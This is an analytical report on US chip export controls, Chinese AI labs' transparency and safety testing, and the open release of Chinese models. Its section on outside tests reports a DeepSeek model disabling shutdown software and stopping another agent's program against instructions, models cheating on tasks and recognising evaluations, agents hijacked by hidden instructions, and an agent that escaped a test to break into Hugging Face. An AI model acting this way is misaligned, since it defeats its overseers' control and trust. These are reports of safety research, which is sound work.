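The controls have probably sped up the use of Chinese chips more than their production, because Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, and extra customers do not give them better equipment or memory. Feith argues that loosening the controls would subsidise Chinese self-reliance. That makes sense for chipmaking equipment, which Huawei's suppliers need, but finished Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's.

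### The case for restricting

Supporters of the controls argue that China's main shortage is compute. Feith calls it the country's main chokepoint because China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity. Chinese companies have described the same shortage for years. Alibaba blamed the controls when it abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business in November 2023. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot publicly acknowledged that Kimi K2 was very slow after releasing it in July 2025, and that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid similar trouble. Trivium China (2026) wrote in April that Chinese labs earned roughly a hundredth as much as their American rivals and had been warning for months that they lacked the chips to serve their customers.

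Chinese companies that fly hard drives to Malaysia and buy from smugglers presumably do need the chips, even if their executives have an interest in blaming a foreign government for their troubles. Most of their complaints concern serving customers, and the shortage has not stopped Chinese labs from training models that are only months behind American ones. It may affect future models indirectly, because a lab with less revenue has less to spend on its next training run.

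Supporters of restrictions also argue that the United States cannot sell chips to Chinese companies without helping the military. Tang and Tran note that a buyer can move chips after importing them or hide the real user behind a shell company. Feith cites a Reuters report that Supermicro's buyers included two universities close to the PLA. Sales can also help the military indirectly. According to MeriTalk, Moolenaar said in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek, whose models the PLA uses, extensive technical support in getting more out of its H800s. A ban on sales to military buyers would not have prevented this. The argument is sound but limited, because it applies to almost any useful technology and there is no good public estimate of how much the PLA gains.

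Finally, supporters of restrictions are right that every chip sold shortens the American lead, but the effect is small. Delivering all the chips BIS had approved by May would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 19% of IFP's October estimate for China. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as IFP's figures imply, that would shorten the lead by ln(1.19) / ln(13) years, or a little under a month. A single lab that received many of the chips could gain considerably more.

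### Moolenaar's 10% cap

In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed a way to decide how much to sell, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). American companies could sell China only chips at most slightly better than the best one China could make in commercial quantities. Officials would set this performance limit from a yearly intelligence assessment, using measures BIS already applies, such as TPP and memory bandwidth. They would also cap China's total compute, from domestic production and imports, at 10% of America's. Moolenaar warned that without this cap, China could accumulate a great deal of compute from chips that individually fell below the performance limit.

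Moolenaar's proposal reflects that he takes Huang's argument seriously. Under it, Chinese companies would keep buying Nvidia's chips because they would be a little better than Huawei's, and could rent chips of the same standard from American cloud companies. Moolenaar opposed the H200 sales because he considered the H200 generations ahead of anything China could make at scale.

The cap would be hard to apply because estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's data suggest that the United States has only seven or eight times as much compute as China, which would put China over the cap and rule out any sales. IFP's sixteenfold ratio, which compares the top labs, would allow some sales. In the simple model, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months before accounting for distillation, so the cap would preserve roughly the lead that America has now. ChinaTalk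 also doubts that the cap should apply to total compute, since a few large clusters of the best chips matter more for frontier training than many weak ones.

### What the remote access rule adds to the lead

In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that the new rule on rented chips adds about six months to the American lead in compute, meaning that Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute about six months later than they would have without the rule. The estimate does not cover the lead in model abilities. It counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad, because frontier training needs large clusters.

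The length of the delay depends mainly on what share of rented compute the rule stops. Each additional 10 percentage points adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay implies that the rule stops roughly half. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article relaying ABC News, reports that IFP's Tim Fist thinks the rule could halve the growth in China's compute in 2027. IFP had expected China to go from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents. With half the growth, China would reach 6.7 million, by a rough estimate about five months later than it otherwise would have.

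The effect on models should be smaller. If China's compute nearly doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves it with about 28% less than it would otherwise have at any given time. In the simple model, that adds only about a month and a half to the American lead in ability. Distillation could reduce the effect further, and ChinaTalk expects the lead in ability to be narrower than the lead in compute. But the effect varies widely between companies, since some labs train mostly on rented chips and others hardly use them for training.

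Beijing may mind the rule less than its labs do. China's commerce ministry condemned it as an abuse of export controls, but the economist Haishi Li told Pak that it means Chinese chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market." The shift to domestic chips also fits the new five-year plan. Lin reports that Kyle Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term while the industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Trivium objected to the same reasoning when Beijing refused the H200, arguing that China can't build a chip industry by depriving that industry's only customers of the chips they need.

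### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

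Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to train on chips abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next flagship, K4, would normally follow around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations estimated that K4 could slip to around mid-2027, and said that chips available in China could not make up for the loss of all its foreign compute. Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, looked for chips to rent in Europe and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to distill.

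These reports fit the claim that compute limits Chinese labs, but they come from anonymous sources and appeared only a week after the rule took effect. Data centers with existing Chinese customers still have until February to get a license, and GLM-5.5 was already late for another reason. So far the evidence is mostly what companies expect to happen. If DeepSeek's V5 is a strong model trained mainly on Huawei chips, that would suggest labs can adapt faster than Moonshot fears.

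### Why enforcement decides the result

BIS has not said how it will judge license applications, and each large approval reduces the delay. The exemption for recommendation software could also reduce it. ByteDance and Alibaba run shopping or video services and also train frontier models, so BIS would have to check what the chips are used for. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, warned that a generous reading of the exemption would create an enormous loophole.

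McGuire also expects Chinese companies to move their rentals to northern Virginia, which the rule does not cover. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he said the Commerce Department could close this gap immediately. He thinks smugglers will also move from the five countries where exports now need a license to others such as Nepal. Industry officials told Mint that some smaller data center companies with only Chinese customers may decide that smuggling their chips into China pays better than finding new tenants.

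Inspectors can catch some chip smuggling, but the US government had only eight export control officers abroad in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Companies can also deceive the officers who visit them. In December 2025, one company showed an officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had allegedly sent to China.

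The historian Chris Miller told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a big shift, and companies appear to expect at least that much. A data center operator that serves Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. If American labs take over the chips that Chinese labs give up, the rule will widen the gap in compute by adding to the American supply as well as reducing the Chinese one. ChinaTalk's estimate covers only the change in Chinese compute.

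Political support is harder to predict. At the December 3 hearing, senators from both parties demanded stricter controls. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports when it should have enforced the law (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Trump had seemed unaware of the rule on the day his government announced it. BIS repeated the February deadline on December 1, so the rule has remained in place so far.

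### The cost of repeated reversals

Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from reversals, such as dropping the AI Diffusion Rule and then allowing the H200, that American chips could be cut off at any time for political reasons. Trivium reported that in 2026 Global Times called it unfair for Nvidia to want non-refundable payment in advance when US policy was so unpredictable. The reversals weaken Huang's case for sales, because even a company that prefers Nvidia has reason to invest in Huawei's software if it doubts the supply will last.

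The reversals have also hurt companies in Southeast Asia, which have invested more than $30 billion in data centers. Many Chinese customers reserved chips there on contracts of five to seven years, an arrangement the Carnegie Endowment described in May 2026 as perfectly legal. BIS now says that renting most of a data center to Chinese companies has required a license since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for discovering a rule that nobody had seen. Some operators had protected themselves with clauses that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed.

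US policy reversals also give Beijing a reason to bargain. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend its blacklist automatically to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. Chinese officials may reasonably hope to negotiate away the remote access rule too. Tang and Tran think part of the trouble is that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or only influence how they develop.

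## What Chinese developers disclose

How well the chip rules work depends partly on facts that Chinese developers don't disclose, such as which chips they train on and whether they have stronger unreleased models. They are much more open about how their models work, and an engineer can often learn more about Kimi or DeepSeek than about Claude or ChatGPT. But Chinese developers publish very little about whether their models are dangerous.

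### What companies file with the regulator

A developer's filing with the internet regulator, the CAC, must include a security assessment. The assessment method comes from a national standard that is officially voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that companies follow the standard anyway because regulators use it to judge whether they have met the binding rules. (The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.) Companies that break the binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) or 5% of turnover.

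Under the 2024 version of the standard, a developer must ask its model at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers all 31 risk categories, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The developer must also check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

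These tests mostly concern a model's answers to users. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models, such as helping someone build biological weapons. A company can apparently complete its filing without measuring its model's hacking ability, in which case the regulator may not know it either.

The CAC publishes only basic details of each approved model, such as its name and maker, and not the test results. Its registry also omits most new versions and all internal systems, so a company's strongest models may be missing. Qian estimates that the registry's dates are about three months late.

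### Weights, methods and costs

Chinese developers disclose much more to engineers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and source code. Many also publish technical reports that competitors can learn from. For example, DeepSeek's report on V3 included the number and type of chips the company used and how long they ran.

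Leading American labs publish less than Chinese developers about how their models are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI and Anthropic at most 3 of 34 points each for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. OpenAI and Google scored nothing for describing the model itself, including basic facts such as its size and architecture, while DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored at least one point.

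Chinese developers that release open models usually do not disclose their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

DeepSeek disclosed more when it submitted its work to a scientific journal. In September 2025, Nature published the company's paper on R1 after eight outside experts had reviewed it. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of what it had reported for training V3, and said it had used 512 H800s. It also acknowledged owning A100s, which it had used in early experiments. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said that web pages in its data might contain some.

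Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax had to disclose their finances before they listed in Hong Kong. According to its prospectus, Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, about seven times its revenue, and most of the money went to computing services. These figures are a useful check on the low training costs that Chinese labs advertise. For example, MiniMax's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 was more than 500 times what it reported paying for the computing to train its M1 model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance do not publish such accounts, though Moonshot will have to if it goes ahead with its own Hong Kong listing.

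### The missing safety tests

SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It counted any specific result for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models, only nine of which had results published by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

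The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, and that 116 of the 857 releases were research models rather than products. If a company publishes tests of its largest model and then releases nine smaller versions without any, it gets credit for one release in ten. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of human control, a finding that does not depend on how it counted releases.

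The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, also found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai had published GLM-5's score on a public hacking benchmark, but to show the model's skill, not as part of a risk assessment. By comparison, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make a known weapon. Moonshot has since made a partial disclosure by publishing a hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

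Chinese companies may run some of the missing tests internally. DeepSeek states in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but it gives no results for particular models. A developer who trains agents at one Chinese lab told Lingua Sinica that the main challenge was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, partly from METR's work. Without results, outsiders cannot tell which companies are careful.

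The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

### How the companies score

Two independent scorecards compare Chinese and American developers. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure. It awards one point for each of 100 items: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and how the company handles problems. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard also covers safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades, counting a C as 2.0 and an A+ as 4.3.

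Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the transparency scores of the two Chinese companies and xAI. The other companies' scores in this table come from a summary by the website AIGazine.

| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for information sharing | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
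| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | C+ | B- | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 32 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | D- | 18 |

DeepSeek scored almost as high as OpenAI on the Transparency Index but only about a fifth as high on the Safety Index. The Transparency Index gives points for publishing weights and methods, while the Safety Index gives points for risk assessments and safety plans, which DeepSeek has not published.

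The transparency scores are dated, because they cover DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both from early 2025. They may also be a little low. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves, and only seven agreed. Z.ai did not reply. The researchers compiled the reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba, and companies that write their own tend to score higher. But the researchers also compiled Anthropic's report, and Anthropic scored higher than every other company in the table.

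The Safety Index depends more on judgment, since each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. It also relies mainly on public information, so a company that tests its models but keeps the results secret gets about the same grade as one that does not test. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

American companies have serious gaps too. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the index stricter, and Meta's fell by 29 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and both Chinese companies, disclosed nothing important about their environmental impact. The Future of Life Institute found that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after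 the company had been using it widely for some time. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The best American labs disclose far more about safety than any Chinese lab, but xAI, which is also American, ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba on safety and last in the table on transparency.

### Commitments and frameworks

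Chinese companies have promised to do more. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called on each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not published safety frameworks by June 2026. One of the institute's reviewers called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

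A Chinese standards committee updated the government's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 under the CAC's supervision. The framework warns that models may acquire resources without permission, deceive the people testing them and hide their abilities. American labs share these concerns. However, the framework is guidance. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Indian Express, it creates no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability, and China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

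Chinese officials may know more about these risks than they publish. In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute linked to the government, tested 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. CAICT's tests have found high risks, but it withholds most of the models' names, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT's regular safety benchmark has also become narrower. The first edition, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

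### What outside tests reveal

Outsiders can test the models to learn some of what developers don't disclose. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered security as well as ability. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

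CAISI later tested censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer agreed with. CAISI found about 26% agreement in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A foreign company that tested the model only in English could easily conclude that it was almost uncensored. The pattern makes sense if Moonshot censors mainly to satisfy the CAC, whose filing rules protect the Chinese public, not users abroad. CAISI had expanded its question set since its DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

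Chinese groups have begun publishing tests as well. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of agents built on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

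Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, so its findings are good evidence that a Chinese company can publicly criticise a famous Chinese model. The state newspaper Global Times presented the findings favourably in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the problems were common to large models and that open weights made outside scrutiny easier.

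A comparison from December 2026 supports Li's first point. The American startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were Nvidia's. Two closed American models also cheated often, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8%.

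Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise its evaluations. American models do this too. In tests by Neo Research, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest for recognising evaluations, at nearly 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Outside testing also usually comes after release, which is too late to stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading.

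### Why the companies publish so little

Chinese law does not require developers to publish safety tests, but this does not explain why Chinese companies choose not to. Leading American labs published safety reports for years before any law required them to.

Fear of legal trouble better explains secrecy about chips. A developer that admits to training on smuggled or restricted hardware gives American investigators evidence against its suppliers, and perhaps against itself. DeepSeek could safely name the H800 because Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. Detailed information about training data could likewise support accusations of distillation or copyright infringement. These legal risks would not stop a company from publishing how often its model helps with cyberattacks.

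Competition also explains some of the secrecy about data, which American labs guard just as closely. It is a less convincing explanation for withholding safety test results, because competitors would gain much less from those than from the weights and methods that Chinese labs already release. A company might still hide a bad result to avoid losing customers, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek suggest that some results would have been bad.

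State secrecy is harder to judge. The state clearly withholds some information, since the registry excludes military research and CAICT doesn't name most companies. But there is little public evidence that officials have told companies to hide safety results, and they let Fangcun publish its safety results.

A shortage of staff may limit what the startups disclose. MiniMax had only 385 employees in September 2025, according to its prospectus. But DeepSeek finds time to write long technical reports, and Alibaba, a far larger company, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The labs' research priorities probably matter more. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese labs have concentrated on capability benchmarks, while Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research. Lingua Sinica found engineers working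 on the safety of their agents while their companies pressed them to release the products as quickly as possible.

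## The open release of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish few safety tests, but most give away their models. This has made Chinese AI popular abroad, and officials in Washington and Beijing are now considering whether to limit open release.

### Why developers give their models away

Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power. It published the model's weights about a week later. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that scarce compute makes publishing the weights more attractive. Once they are public, cloud companies can run the model on their own chips and serve customers Moonshot has no capacity for. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and direct access.

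Export controls strengthen this motive. Mint pointed out in 2025 that DeepSeek can't easily buy Nvidia's best chips, but Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing models, can. Alibaba has a large cloud business and less need of other companies' chips. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private.

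Publication also helps a little-known company win trust and users abroad, and it helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, which makes an open company more attractive to them. The state also encourages the practice. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI.

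K3's weights are open, but its license places conditions on some commercial uses. A company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This lets Moonshot share in the revenue of large hosts. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies can use the model internally for free and without restriction.

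### Who uses them

DeepSeek's share of AI usage on Vercel, an American platform for building web applications, rose from 1% in April 2026 to 23% in June, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits, Huang and Li reported in The Wall Street Journal. If the spending share was 3%, DeepSeek's models cost about a tenth as much per unit of usage as the other models on Vercel. The rise followed the release of V4 in late April and a 75% price cut on V4 Pro in May, so price probably explains much of it.

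In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate China's share of the whole market, because the platform attracts developers who switch models easily and misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

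American companies mostly use Chinese models for easier work. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, uses American models for high-stakes tasks and often DeepSeek or Zhipu for simpler ones. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

Outside the United States, open weights appeal to developers who want to adapt a large model cheaply. American models' share of downloads on Hugging Face fell from 60% to 16% in about four years, according to The Wire China. A Malaysian consultant told the magazine that developers want the biggest model available and that no Western open model comes close to the Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, while Google's open Gemma 4 has 31 billion.

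Uptake in Southeast Asia is weaker than the download figures suggest. The head of one Singaporean startup estimates that half of the city's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models and the other half use only Western ones. In Indonesia, a researcher who worked with students at ten universities found that none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily and most relied on ChatGPT. A Huawei cloud partner there had signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten were interested in AI models. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced that the country would adopt DeepSeek as a national model, but another ministry disowned the project two days later.

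### What release changes

A company that runs a closed model can ban an abusive customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once other people have the weights. The filters that check a closed model's requests and answers usually run on the company's servers, so they aren't part of a download. A downloaded model keeps its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a user can remove it by training the model on examples of compliance.

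The chip rules limit the hardware that Chinese companies can buy or rent. They don't prevent those companies from releasing open models, and an American or Indian company can legally run a Chinese model such as Kimi on its own Nvidia chips. The one US rule that controlled model weights exempted open weights, and the government never enforced it.

Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike cited by Ding and Anderson. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AISI has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models.

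Open models also help defenders. In 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and spent four and a half days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to decrypt files the agent had hidden, which let it reconstruct the attack. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness ultimately makes AI safer. But defenders often have alternatives to open models. Anthropic, for instance, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, while a criminal group has to use models that nobody monitors.

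### The British and American test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The two institutes ran two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

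The other test, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI also used to estimate the lag. The model starts with access to the network, which has about 20 computers, and may use at most 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
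| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was better than the previous best open-weight model but far behind the best American ones. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker may get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

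An attacker can also run K3 more than once. If its true success rate is one in ten, 20 runs give an 88% chance of at least one success. But ten test runs are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the end that was built in on purpose. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

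The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 is weaker at hacking than at general programming. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into general programming.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming tasks. The model still beat its predecessor on the company's internal hacking test, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

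Removing the data lowered the model's score on that test from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Its odds of success fell from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, a loss of about 140 points on CAISI's ability scale. American models recently gained that many points in about two and a half months. If hacking ability grows at a similar pace, ordinary progress will make up the loss in about the same time.

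Someone else could also restore the lost capability by training the published model on hacking material. Fangcun's Li Xiaojian told Ding and Anderson that removing the data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk. Moonshot says it aims to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a loose limit, because closed American models set that frontier and K3 was far below it.

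Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

### The risks of using a Chinese model

DeepSeek's app and online service send user data to China. The US Department of Homeland Security says that DeepSeek stores this data on Chinese servers and that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Businesses can avoid this risk by running the weights themselves or paying a trusted host. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers.

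Running a model locally doesn't remove flaws in the weights. CAISI found that hidden instructions hijacked agents built on a DeepSeek model far more often than agents built on American models, and the same weakness would exist on an American server. Political bias can also carry over. The Wire China found that NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built with DeepSeek for Muslims, answers questions about the Uyghurs in ways that match the Chinese government's justifications for its policies.

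James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that models of unknown origin might "phone home" with users' data. Weights can't open an internet connection by themselves, so the danger comes from software that ships with them or from an agent that has permission to use the internet. A company can inspect the software and restrict the agent, but nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by reading trillions of weights.

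A third risk is dependence on future releases. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does, but it doesn't improve, and within months it falls well behind newer models. A company that has built its products around Qwen therefore needs Alibaba to keep publishing new versions. Alibaba's decision to keep its latest flagship private shows that it may stop, and Beijing could also stop other developers from publishing.

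### American restrictions

DHS ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products on July 24, 2026, and the order became public on October 19. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. A contractor that finds it has supplied such a product, or used one in its government work, must report this within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

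The case for the ban is strong for DeepSeek's app, since a government employee could easily paste sensitive information into it, but weaker for software that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data center. DHS warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it disregarded understandings between Xi and Trump, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

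*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would ban federal use of AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. The bar would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs, including through distillation.

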